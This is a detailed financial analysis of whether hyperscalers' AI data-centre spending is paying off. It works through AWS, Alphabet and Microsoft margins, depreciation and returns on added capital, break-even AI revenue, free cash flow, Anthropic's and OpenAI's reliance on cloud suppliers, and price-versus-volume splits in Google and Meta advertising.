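Measuring from a weak quarter can make a recovery look like progress. In the third quarter of 2024, AWS earned $10.4 billion on sales of about $27.5 billion, a margin of 38%. The margin fell in 2025, so its rise to 38.7% in 2026 was mostly a recovery. Over the two years it rose by less than a percentage point, before any correction for severance.

Comparing only the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 also misses a peak in Alphabet's margin. Excluding the 2025 fine and the Waymo charge, the margin was 33.9% in the third quarter of 2025 and 33.4% in the fourth. It rose to 36.1% in the first quarter of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), then fell to 34.0% in the second and 31.8% in the third. From the first quarter of 2026 to the third, revenue grew 16%, but operating income rose only from $39.7 billion to $40.6 billion.

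Comparing one quarter with the next can also mislead, since many businesses are seasonal. Microsoft's forecast implies that its operating margin will fall by about three percentage points in the December 2026 quarter. It fell by about two points in the same quarter a year earlier, so most of the drop is probably seasonal. Comparing each quarter with the same one a year earlier, over several years, avoids most of these problems.

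Microsoft's old Intelligent Cloud unit, mainly Azure and server software, shows what comparing more quarters can add. Its quarterly reports give growth in revenue, direct costs and gross profit in both dollars and percentages, so readers can calculate its gross margins to within about a percentage point.

| Quarter to | Revenue growth | Growth of direct costs | Gross margin a year earlier | Gross margin |
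|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 28% | 43% | 64% | 60% |
| December 2025 | 29% | 44% | 63% | 58% |
| March 2026 | 30% | 47% | 62% | 56% |

The unit lost about eight percentage points of gross margin in a year and a half. Microsoft attributed the fall in the last of these quarters to continued investment in AI infrastructure, partly offset by efficiency gains in Azure. Over the same period, the company's operating margin held steady or rose. Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Microsoft’s Q1 Earnings Call* puts it at 46.3% for the March 2026 quarter, in line with the year before. Anyone following only the company's operating margin would have missed the unit's decline. The new reporting units make the unit's margin harder to follow, because Agents and Infra also includes the more profitable office software.

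The pressure on that unit began before the AI boom, but an accounting change obscured it. In the year to June 2023, Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its servers would last. Intelligent Cloud's gross margin fell only slightly that year, but Microsoft disclosed that it would have fallen by three points without the change.

A series of quarters can also show when depreciation began to grow faster than revenue. At Amazon, that was around the start of 2025. In the last quarter of 2024, its sales grew about 10% and its depreciation 13%, but depreciation would have grown only about 6% without the $920 million Amazon booked for retiring equipment early. In the first half of 2025, depreciation rose 24% and sales 11%. Amazon had shortened the useful life of some equipment that January, but this explains only about $0.7 billion of the $5.8 billion increase in depreciation. In the third quarter,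 depreciation rose 25% and sales 13%.

Alphabet had passed that point by the third quarter of 2025 at the latest, when its depreciation rose 41% and its revenue 16%. In the third quarter of 2026, they rose 49% and 25%. Depreciation was 4.5% of revenue in the third quarter of 2024, 5.5% in the same quarter of 2025 and 6.6% in 2026. To keep its operating margin level over those two years, Alphabet would have had to cut its other costs by about two cents per dollar of revenue.

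## Calculating the return on added capital

A company's operating margin can rise while each dollar invested in the business earns less, because the margin doesn't measure how much capital the company needed to produce its revenue. An analyst has to divide income by capital to measure the return on that capital.

### A rising margin with a falling return

Return on invested capital is operating income after tax divided by the capital tied up in the business. It is also the product of two ratios:

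> return on invested capital = operating margin after tax × revenue per dollar of capital

Amazon publishes the assets of its cloud business, AWS, so an outsider can calculate both ratios. The table uses assets at the end of each period and assumes a 20% tax rate, close to what Amazon paid in 2025. The last row comes from Amazon's (2026) first-quarter filing.

| AWS | Operating margin | Margin after tax | Revenue per dollar of assets | Return after tax |
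|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27.1% | 21.7% | $0.84 | 18.2% |
| 2024 | 37.0% | 29.6% | $0.69 | 20.4% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 28.3% | $0.51 | 14.4% |
| Year to March 2026 | 35.2% | 28.1% | $0.47 | 13.1% |

Between 2023 and 2025, AWS's margin rose by eight points, but its return fell by almost four because it needed about 64% more assets to bring in each dollar of revenue. The company in Case B shows a similar pattern.

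Part of the drop is because the assets include unfinished data centres. The return before tax was still about 16% in the year to March 2026, above the 10% to 14% that the CMA estimates investors require.

### What the new capital earned

The return on invested capital averages the returns on old and new investments. To judge the new ones, an analyst divides the rise in yearly operating income by the capital added. From 2023 to 2025, AWS's operating income rose by $21.0 billion and its assets by $144.1 billion, a return on added capital of 15% before tax. AWS had earned 23% on its assets in 2023, so the added assets lowered the average. Measured against only the $117.4 billion rise in property and equipment, the return was 18%.

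That calculation compares income with capital over the same two years. But a data centre takes time to build and fill, so this year's extra income may come from last year's spending. The result depends heavily on the lag an analyst assumes between spending and income.

AWS's quarterly operating income rose from $11.43 billion to $17.77 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Multiplying the $6.34 billion rise by four gives $25.4 billion a year. If AWS bore all of Amazon's $1.8 billion severance charge in the 2025 quarter, the rise excluding that charge was $18.2 billion a year. The table divides both annual figures by the net property that AWS added in three different periods.

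| When AWS added the capital | Approximate lag | Net property added | Return before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2026 | None | $130–140bn | 13–19% |
| Calendar 2025 | Nine months | $79bn | 23–32% |
| Calendar 2024 | 21 months | $38bn | 48–67% |

The second and third rows use year-end figures from Amazon's filings, so the lags are slightly shorter than one and two years. The first row is an estimate based on additions of $41.5 billion from Amazon's first-quarter filing, the $43.3 billion and $51.1 billion implied by Fitzgerald's figures for the next two quarters, and rougher numbers for the end of 2025 and for depreciation.

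The return more than triples from the first row to the last, although all three rows use the same income. When a company roughly doubles its spending every year, each extra year of lag means dividing that income by about half as much capital.

Alphabet's return is also higher with a lag. Excluding fines, its quarterly operating income rose by $5.9–6.9 billion over the year, or $24–28 billion annualised. With no lag, that is a return of 17% to 22% on the $126–137 billion of net property it added. Its capital spending was $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If it spent no more than that in any earlier quarter, it added at most about $80 billion after depreciation in the year to September 2025, and the return with a one-year lag is at least 29%.

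For a two-year comparison that includes Alphabet, the four largest spenders can be taken together. Fitzgerald calculates that their spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of what they spent in the whole of 2024, which makes the 2024 total about $250 billion. Without one-off charges, their combined operating income rose by about $93 billion a year. That is 37% of their 2024 spending, but only 15% of the roughly $630 billion they spent in the year to September 2026. (These two figures use total spending, including replacements, so they are lower than they would be on net property.)

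### Choosing a lag

Servers should start earning soon after they arrive, at least while computing is scarce. Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast, D'Innocenzio reported. Buildings take longer, but most of the money goes on servers, so a lag of a year or less seems more realistic than two years.

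AWS's revenue offers a rough check. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $13 billion higher than a year earlier, or $52 billion annualised. If the property added in 2024 had produced the whole increase, each dollar of that property would have brought in $1.37 a year. If the property added in 2025 had produced it, the figure would be 65 cents. The second figure is much more believable, because AWS's sales in 2025 were 68 cents per dollar of all its property.

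This doesn't prove that the lag is nine months. Some of the extra revenue may have come from older machines, because prices rose or the machines were used more. Income from the older machines might also have fallen without the new spending, in which case the new capital produced more than the rise in income. It is safest to publish the return at several lags and to distrust any claim that holds at only one.

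A single year can also be unrepresentative. In calendar 2025, AWS's operating income rose by $5.8 billion, which was 7% of the property it added that year. The same calculation for 2024 gave 40%. Severance lowered the 2025 figure, as did that year's cut in server lives, which Amazon said mainly affected AWS.

### Why a first-year return misleads

Even with the right lag, the return on added capital in the first year isn't the return the investment will earn over its life. A $100 server that earns a true 10% a year over six years can show very different first-year figures:

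- If its cash earnings stay level, it has to earn $22.96 a year. After $16.67 of depreciation, its first-year operating income is $6.29, a return of 6%.
- If its earnings fall by 30% a year as newer machines arrive, it has to earn $42.85 in the first year. Its operating income is then $26.18, a return of 26%.

AWS's 13% to 19% return on added capital could reflect an excellent investment or a mediocre one, depending on how quickly the new machines' earnings decline. Knowing how much income a given year's machines still earn three or four years later would help show which, but no company publishes that.

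### How much AI revenue a build-out needs

The reverse calculation starts with the spending and works out the revenue needed to justify it. A build-out breaks even for its investors when:

> yearly AI revenue = capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + required return × capital

For a $100 billion build-out, suppose running costs are $20 billion a year, the same proportion as for the $100 server. The first-year requirement is:

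| Useful life | Required return of 10% | Required return of 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $46.7bn | $50.7bn |
| Four years | $55.0bn | $59.0bn |
| Three years | $63.3bn | $67.3bn |

Cutting the chips' assumed life from six years to three adds $16.7 billion a year to the revenue needed, while moving from the lowest required return to the highest adds only $4 billion. How long the chips last therefore matters much more here than the cost of capital.

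The formula is a little too strict after the first year, because depreciation reduces the capital on which investors need a return. With a six-year life and a 10% return, steady revenue of $43.0 billion a year would be enough. But steady revenue is a generous assumption. If earnings after running costs fall by 30% a year, the build-out needs $62.9 billion of revenue in its first year.

*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, by four Microsoft researchers (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026), describes a steady fall in the price per token for any given level of model intelligence. To earn the same return, a provider has to cut its cost per token at least as fast. Much of that cost is depreciation on hardware it has already bought. It can't renegotiate what it paid, so it has to get more output from the same machines.

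Their own experiment shows one way to do this. Long and short requests to an AI model usually share the same machines, and the long ones slow down the rest. The researchers took one peak hour of Microsoft's production traffic in one region, split the requests into three groups by length, and ran each group on separate machines. About 70% of requests were in the shortest group. Separating the groups roughly halved the number of chips needed to serve the same requests.

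If a saving of that size held across a whole fleet, it would be a true and very large productivity gain. In the break-even formula, the same work would need $50 billion of equipment instead of $100 billion. But one busy hour in one region is weak evidence that it would hold, and other providers may already do something similar.

The same researchers cite an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will spend over $700 billion in 2026, about 75% of it on AI. On the table's assumptions, the companies would need between $245 billion and $353 billion of AI revenue a year to justify that one year's AI spending of about $525 billion, depending on useful life and required return. By comparison, AWS's total revenue is running at $184 billion a year.

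### Why accounts rarely show AI revenue

Companies rarely publish the AI revenue needed to complete that comparison, partly out of secrecy and partly because it is hard to separate from other revenue. When Meta uses AI to choose better adverts, it records the extra revenue as advertising revenue. When Microsoft adds AI features to an office subscription, someone has to decide how much of the price is for AI. Search answers written with AI appear beside the same adverts as before.

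Even in cloud computing, where customers pay for AI directly, AI revenue is hard to separate from other revenue. Jassy told investors that when customers spend more on AI, they also buy more ordinary computing, storage and networking. If so, revenue from AI services alone understates what the AI build-out brings in. But adding all the other services that AI customers buy overstates it, because they would have bought some of them anyway.

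AI's share of the capital is also hard to separate, since one data centre can serve AI and everything else. For most companies, the only workable test is to compare all the added income with all the added capital, as above, even though this covers more than AI.

### What free cash flow adds

The return on added capital is calculated using depreciation, which depends on the useful lives that companies choose for their assets. Free cash flow doesn't rely on either, and it also shows how much of the capital spending a company can fund from its own operations.

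Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70%, from $209.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62.4 billion a year later. It was still $150.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, so 60% of the year's decline came in the last quarter, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow.

Some of that was unrelated to data centres. Alphabet's $9.1 billion outflow included paying an old European fine and building up stocks of chip systems it intends to sell.

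A company can have negative free cash flow whether its investments are good or bad. The company in the earlier example that doubled its server purchases each year had a large outflow, although every server earned about 20% a year. The difference between good and bad investments appears only later, in whether the machines earn back their cost.

Separating spending on replacement from spending on growth makes the figure more useful. Amazon (2026) reported cash from operations of $139.5 billion and free cash flow of $11.2 billion for 2025, which implies capital spending of $128.3 billion. Depreciation was $41.9 billion. If Amazon had spent only that much, enough in principle to replace what wore out, its free cash flow would have been about $98 billion.

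That number is only as accurate as the estimates of useful lives used to calculate it. It also assumes that Amazon could have stopped growing without losing existing customers, which is doubtful when rivals are adding capacity as fast as they can.

Free cash flow is most useful as a warning about funding. In March 2026 Amazon issued $53.8 billion of bonds, which raised the face value of its long-term debt from $68.8 billion to $122.6 billion in a single quarter. At around 5%, the interest on the new bonds is under $3 billion a year, which Amazon can easily pay, since AWS earned about $61 billion of operating income in the year to September 2026. A less profitable company could struggle to pay its interest even if its data centres eventually paid off, because interest is due before the data centres are fully used.

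The required return should be higher than that 5%, which bondholders accept because shareholders take the losses first. St. Amant and colleagues worry that investors may be close to the limit of the risk they will take, which would raise the cost of capital for the whole industry. In the break-even table, each extra percentage point of required return adds $1 billion a year to the break-even amount for every $100 billion spent.

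### How long to wait

According to the CMA's figures, AWS's margin rose between 2020 and 2024, while its return on assets fell slightly. Its capital spending rose sharply after that.

| AWS, as a share of sales | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to property | 27% | 50% | 75% | 110% |
| Depreciation | 14% | 12% | 17% | 19% |
| All other operating costs | 59% | 51% | 48% | 43% |
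| Operating margin | 27% | 37% | 35% | 38% |

AWS more than doubled its additions to property in 2024, and its sales grew 19% that year and 20% the next. Growth rose to 24% in the last quarter of 2025, then to 28%, 37% and 39% in the first three quarters of 2026. Someone judging the build-out by revenue growth would have called it a failure after one year and a success after two and a half.

AWS kept raising its spending throughout, so the timing of its fast growth in 2026 doesn't show that the lag is about two years. The growth could just as well come from what it bought in 2025.

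The margin held up because costs other than depreciation fell by 16 cents per dollar of sales, more than covering the extra depreciation. Depreciation will keep rising for years, so AWS needs either more savings of that kind or much faster growth in sales.

The telecoms boom is a more discouraging precedent. After the United States opened its telecoms market to more competition in 1996, companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and a number of them went bankrupt in the early 2000s. The cables remained useful for decades, often to new owners who had bought them cheaply, so the investment was valuable to the economy even though it ruined some of the companies that paid for it.

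Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, make the same point about the dot-com years, when the internet became as important as its promoters hoped but many internet companies were worth far less than their share prices implied. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. In their view, the largest infrastructure companies have substantial support from actual revenue, while some AI developers, application start-ups and speculative data centre projects have much less.

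Companies have less time to find customers for idle servers than they had for idle fibre. The calculation below assumes a 10% required return and equipment that ages whether or not anyone uses it.

| | Extra yearly earnings needed after a one-year delay | After a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Servers lasting six years | 26% | 66% |
| Fibre or buildings lasting thirty years | 11% | 23% |

A server with a six-year life that stands idle for two years has only four left to earn back its cost plus the return investors missed. So an analyst can reasonably give a new data centre a year or two to fill up, but if servers bought in 2024 aren't earning well by 2027, they are unlikely to make up the shortfall later, though the buildings and power connections might still be worth having.

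### Amazon's forecast and its critics

Management argues that the returns will come from growth. Jassy expects AWS's sales to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Asked about the spending, he said it might be "more convenient" to spread it over 25 years but that the opportunity wouldn't last that long, and that "we can fund this plan". According to 鲍's account of the call, management also expects a strong long-run return on invested capital.

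AWS's sales should reach about $175 billion in 2026, so two years of growth at the forecast 40% would take them to about $344 billion in 2028. At the current margin of 38.7%, operating income would be $133 billion, up from $45.6 billion in 2025. The return on this growth depends on how much capital AWS adds to achieve it.

| Return on added capital, 2025 to 2028, before tax | Margin of 38.7% | Margin of 30% |
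|---|---|---|
| Spending stays at the third-quarter rate | 21% | 14% |
| Spending is 30% higher in 2027 and 2028 | 16% | 11% |

These rough estimates assume that depreciation stays at about 14% of net property a year, as in early 2026. The first row also assumes that AWS spends $51.1 billion a quarter. The second row may be more accurate, because Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Even in that row, the return exceeds the CMA's range for the required return if the margin holds. With a 30% margin, the return is only about what investors require, even though AWS hits its sales forecast exactly.

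So a sceptic can accept the growth forecast and need only believe that rising depreciation or falling prices will cut the margin by nine percentage points. AWS's margin was below 30% as recently as 2023.

The fall in Amazon's shares after the results suggests that many investors were sceptical too. Poor share returns are weak evidence about productivity, though, even if they tend to follow heavy investment, as critics often argue. A shareholder's return depends on the price paid, so a company can become much more productive and still disappoint people who bought its shares expecting even more. A heavy spender can also waste money on one project while running everything else better than before.

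Wang and Chen cite research finding that when an industry's shares soar, a crash becomes more likely but average returns afterwards aren't necessarily lower, so a sharp rise in share prices isn't a reliable sign of poor returns either.

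## Checking who pays for the revenue

A cloud company earns a return on new data centres only while customers keep paying to use them. Some of its largest customers are AI developers that spend more than they earn. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, one of these developers. If investors stopped funding such developers, cloud revenue could fall no matter how efficiently the data centres ran.

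Several companies record revenue from the same AI service. For example, an insurer pays a developer to draft letters, the developer rents computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia. Wang and Chen cite a quarter in which $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion in revenue came from data centres.

The chip maker records its profit long before the cloud company records most of the chip's cost. If a chip costs $30 to make and sells for $100, the chip maker reports a $70 profit on delivery. The cloud company depreciates the chip over six years, so it records an expense of only about $4 in the first quarter. The two companies can therefore report a large combined profit for that quarter even if no outside customer has paid for anything.

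### Three arrangements that people call circular

Critics of the AI boom often call this revenue "circular", a word they use for three different arrangements. One is an ordinary supply chain, like a farmer selling wheat to a mill that sells flour to a baker. Adding up the three businesses' sales overstates how much people spent on bread, but the revenue is sound because it all ultimately comes from the people who buy the bread.

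A cloud company can also sell to a developer whose revenue from customers doesn't cover its costs, with outside investors making up the difference. The cloud company keeps the cash, but it could lose the developer's business if the investors stop funding it.

The weakest revenue comes from customers that the seller itself finances. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) sets out the terms on which Anthropic's suppliers fund it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and may provide another $15 billion, in steps that depend on computing-capacity milestones. (Zinner describes these as milestones for Anthropic to meet, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes them as Amazon's.)

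Chip companies also help finance Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). An announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, lists the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as investors in an Anthropic funding round.

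### Adding the accounts together

To see whether outside customers cover the costs, an analyst can add the developer's accounts to the cloud company's. Suppose a developer earns $7 from outside customers, pays a cloud company $10 for computing and has $4 of other costs. Supplying the computing costs the cloud company $6.

| | Developer | Cloud company | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from outside customers | $7 | $0 | $7 |
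| Payment for computing | −$10 | +$10 | $0 |
| Cost of supplying the computing | $0 | −$6 | −$6 |
| Other costs | −$4 | $0 | −$4 |
| Operating income | −$7 | $4 | −$3 |

The cloud company has a 40% margin, but the two companies together lose $3. The $10 payment cancels out in the combined total because it is revenue for one and a cost for the other. If the cloud company raised its price to $12, its margin would rise to 50% and the developer's loss would rise to $9, but their combined loss would still be $3.

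Someone has to cover the developer's $7 loss. If outside investors do, the cloud company keeps its $4 profit. If the cloud company covers it by buying $7 of new shares in the developer, it receives $10 and pays out $13, assuming its $6 of costs are all paid in cash. The $3 shortfall equals the two companies' combined loss, but the cloud company's operating margin is still 40%.

Free cash flow doesn't show this either, because buying shares isn't capital spending. Amazon spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items in the first half of 2026, up from $1.7 billion a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). None of that money reduced its free cash flow, but any of it that AWS received back as payment for computing increased it.

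The example also leaves out the capital charge. AWS has about $2.10 of assets for each dollar of yearly revenue, so $10 of computing would need about $21 of assets. A 10% charge on those assets raises the combined loss to about $5.

A combined loss shows that outside customers don't yet pay enough to cover the whole cost of serving them and developing the product, but the spending isn't necessarily wasteful. Suppose the developer used half of the computing to train its next model. Supplying that half cost the cloud company $3, which equals the combined loss, so the current products break even and the loss comes entirely from developing a future one. But if the developer has to train a new model every year just to keep its customers, training is a running cost, like electricity.

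The loss also doesn't show whether the cloud company has become more productive. If the cost of supplying the same computing fell from $6 to $5, that would be a productivity gain even if the developer later went bankrupt.

### How much of the computing bill customers cover

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the developers' own revenue has grown very quickly. By Zinner's account, Anthropic's computing bill was about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, its revenue was well above the bill.

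| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Computing bill | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.39 |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.5bn | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 |

The bills for the first two quarters are calculated from percentages of revenue that Zinner and Dina give.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier and that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

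Anthropic could have paid its suppliers without the $15 billion that Google and Amazon spent on its shares. That sum equals about four-fifths of Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026, but the company's revenue over those months was $33 billion. It also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

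The third quarter was less encouraging than the second. About 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went on extra computing, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blames the loss on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts. If the short-term price was about 55% higher, that alone would explain the whole fall in revenue per dollar of computing since the second quarter. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

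OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is in a weaker position. It had revenue of $10.0 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. OpenAI's margin improved from −150% to −109% because revenue grew faster than the loss in percentage terms, but costs rose by about $4.1 billion from the previous quarter while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

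Revenue covered 48% of OpenAI's adjusted costs, so it covered the computing bill only if computing made up less than 48% of those costs. At Anthropic, computing was about 69% of adjusted costs. If OpenAI's share was the same, its computing bill was $14.4 billion, and revenue covered about 70% of that.

An analyst can use these figures to repeat the combined calculation for the two developers. The table uses AWS's third-quarter margin of 38.7% as the assumed margin for their suppliers. Actual margins on such large contracts may well be lower.

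| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Operating loss, including share-based pay | $0.6bn | $13.5bn |
| Computing bill | $9.9bn | $14.4bn (assumed) |
| Suppliers' operating income on it | $3.8bn | $5.6bn |
| Developer and suppliers together | $3.3bn profit | $7.9bn loss |

Unlike the companies in the worked example, Anthropic and its suppliers made a combined profit, as long as the suppliers' margin was above 6%. With AWS's ratio of assets to revenue, the capital charge would be $2.1 billion at a 10% required return and $2.9 billion at 14%, which leaves a small surplus. OpenAI and its suppliers made a combined loss at this margin, whatever the size of OpenAI's computing bill. Even if computing had made up all of OpenAI's adjusted costs, that loss would have been more than $5 billion.

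### Which customers are outsiders

The calculation counts all of a developer's revenue as coming from outside, which isn't quite right. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. An analyst who adds their accounts to Anthropic's has to subtract those purchases too. Some other customers are presumably start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money, so investment may still be funding part of the revenue that remains.

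The two developers also count revenue differently. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic includes the full value of what cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company's marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer's revenue is $100 by Anthropic's method and $80 by OpenAI's, but its profit is the same under both.

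How a company counts its partners' sales can make a large difference to its reported revenue. In October 2026, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) attributed the higher figure to counting partners' sales in full.

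Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If that share held in the third quarter and the marketplaces kept 20% of those sales, Anthropic's revenue for the quarter would be $15.3 billion by OpenAI's method, and computing costs would equal 65% of revenue instead of 58%.

### How much cloud companies depend on developers

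Anthropic's total computing bill equals 9% of the combined third-quarter sales of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. Anthropic also buys from other suppliers, so its actual share is smaller, leaving aside any commission the three providers earn on Anthropic's own sales. Even if all of OpenAI's adjusted costs, including salaries, had also gone to the three providers, the two developers would have accounted for 28% of their sales, so most cloud revenue comes from other customers, at least for now.

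Developers make up more of the order backlog, the contracted sales that the cloud company hasn't yet delivered. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. OpenAI had agreed the previous October to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Anthropic has committed to pay all three cloud companies a minimum amount, whether or not it uses the capacity. The amounts are from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The last two columns show these amounts spread evenly over the time left and compared with current annualised sales.

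| | Minimum | Until | Average per year | Share of cloud sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $121.3bn | July 2033 | $18bn | 14% |
| AWS | $110.0bn | April 2036 | $11bn | 6% |
| Azure | $44.9bn | May 2033 | $7bn | 5% |

Dividing each minimum by the cloud company's published backlog gives the smallest share of it that Anthropic can account for, provided the backlog includes the contract. But a backlog becomes revenue only if the customer can pay, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's revenue could fall by about 42% from its third-quarter level and still cover that quarter's computing bill, but the bill is about to grow.

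Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI, another supplier, about $3.1 billion a month once all of that capacity arrives in December 2026. Adding the three averages in the table brings the total to about $73 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice after early 2027, so Anthropic could end about half of that commitment.

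Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion. That total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). To recoup these commitments, Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Reaching $200 billion a year would take about three more quarters if revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, or six at 20%. Williams leaves open whether the third-quarter slowdown was temporary or a sign that demand is nearing its limit.

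### Investment gains in net income

A cloud company that owns part of a developer also records a gain in net income when the developer's value rises. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had $53.4 billion of non-operating income, about two-thirds of its pre-tax profit. Most of that income came from such gains, mainly on Anthropic.

Anthropic's shares didn't trade on an exchange, so investors revalued theirs when Anthropic sold similar shares at a new price. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an investor's filing, presumably Amazon's given the amount, that records a $50.5 billion increase for this reason. The increase brought in no cash, and Amazon's cash flow statement subtracts the whole $53.4 billion from net income to calculate cash from operations.

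The same rise in value can appear as a loss in the developer's accounts. Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, against an operating loss of $0.6 billion. Most of the difference was a charge on its convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, so the liability grows as the shares gain value. Amazon's net income and Anthropic's net loss both mostly reflected investors' growing enthusiasm for Anthropic, so they are poor evidence that Amazon was thriving or that Anthropic was close to collapse.

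Net income can also understate growth in a company's operating income. Alphabet booked an $8.7 billion loss on shares in its third quarter, and its net income fell although its operating income rose. Operating income excludes gains and losses on shares, but it includes the profit on computing sold to developers, so an analyst who uses it instead of net income still has to check whether those developers can pay.

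## Finding out why a margin rose

A company's margin may still be higher than a year ago after an analyst has removed one-off items, checked depreciation, subtracted a capital charge and confirmed that customers can pay. AI may have made the company more productive, but higher prices, a shortage of computing power, job cuts or a change in what the company sells could also have raised the margin. The analyst should test those other explanations first, because companies rarely measure AI's effect directly.

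### Splitting growth into price and volume

Revenue growth combines growth in the quantity sold with growth in the price:

> 1 + revenue growth = (1 + volume growth) × (1 + price growth)

Cloud companies publish neither volume growth nor price growth, but the large advertising companies publish both. According to Rijo, paid clicks on Google's search and other properties rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026, and the average cost per click rose 4%. Together these give growth of 12% (1.08 × 1.04), which matches the revenue growth for this business in EconoTimes' *Meta Ad Revenue Growth Outpaces Alphabet’s Google Search & Other at 26%* (2026). About two-thirds of the growth therefore came from more clicks.

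The slowdown in Google's search revenue came from volume too. Over the first nine months of 2026, clicks rose 11% and their price rose 4%, so clicks must have grown by 12% or 13% in the first half. Yet Alphabet reported its fastest growth in search queries for five years, so a smaller share of searches probably ends in a click on an advert. Google pays for the computing behind every search but charges only for clicks, so this trend would reduce the margin.

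A change in the mix of adverts sold can also change the average price, even if each individual price stays the same. The number of Google's adverts shown on other companies' websites and apps fell 14%, and their average price rose 14%. Suppose website adverts stay at $1 per thousand and app adverts at $3. If Google goes from selling 80,000 website adverts and 20,000 app adverts to selling 60,000 and 26,000, volume drops 14% and the average price rises 15%. Rijo reports such a shift, with Google's app advertising business growing and its website business shrinking.

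### Why a better advert costs more

Meta's advertising revenue has grown at a fairly steady rate, but more of the growth now comes from price.

| Meta, change from a year earlier | Adverts shown | Average price per advert | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 14% | 10% | 25% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 18% | 6% | 25% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | 12% | 28% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10% | 14% | 25% |

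The 2025 volumes come from Meta (2025) and Meta's year-end release, the second-quarter figures from Meta (2026), and the latest row from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* attributes most of the 10% price rise in 2025 to better-performing adverts, and describes AI as the key to that improvement. Suppose a shoe shop pays $10 to show 1,000 adverts and gets two sales, so each sale costs it $5 in advertising. If better targeting raises sales to 2.28 per thousand adverts, the shop can pay $11.40 per thousand, 14% more, and still spend $5 per sale. Meta sells adverts by auction, so shops competing for the same space will bid the price up to about that level, even if Meta has no power to set it.

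In that case the 14% is extra output of better quality, and an analyst who counts only the number of adverts will miss it. But the table also fits a less flattering explanation, that advertisers with growing budgets were competing for space that was growing more slowly. Prices have grown fastest when the number of adverts grew slowest. The mix of countries doesn't explain the rise. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*, reports that the number of adverts shown in the Asia-Pacific region has grown 24% this year, and adverts there tend to be cheaper, which pulls the average price down.

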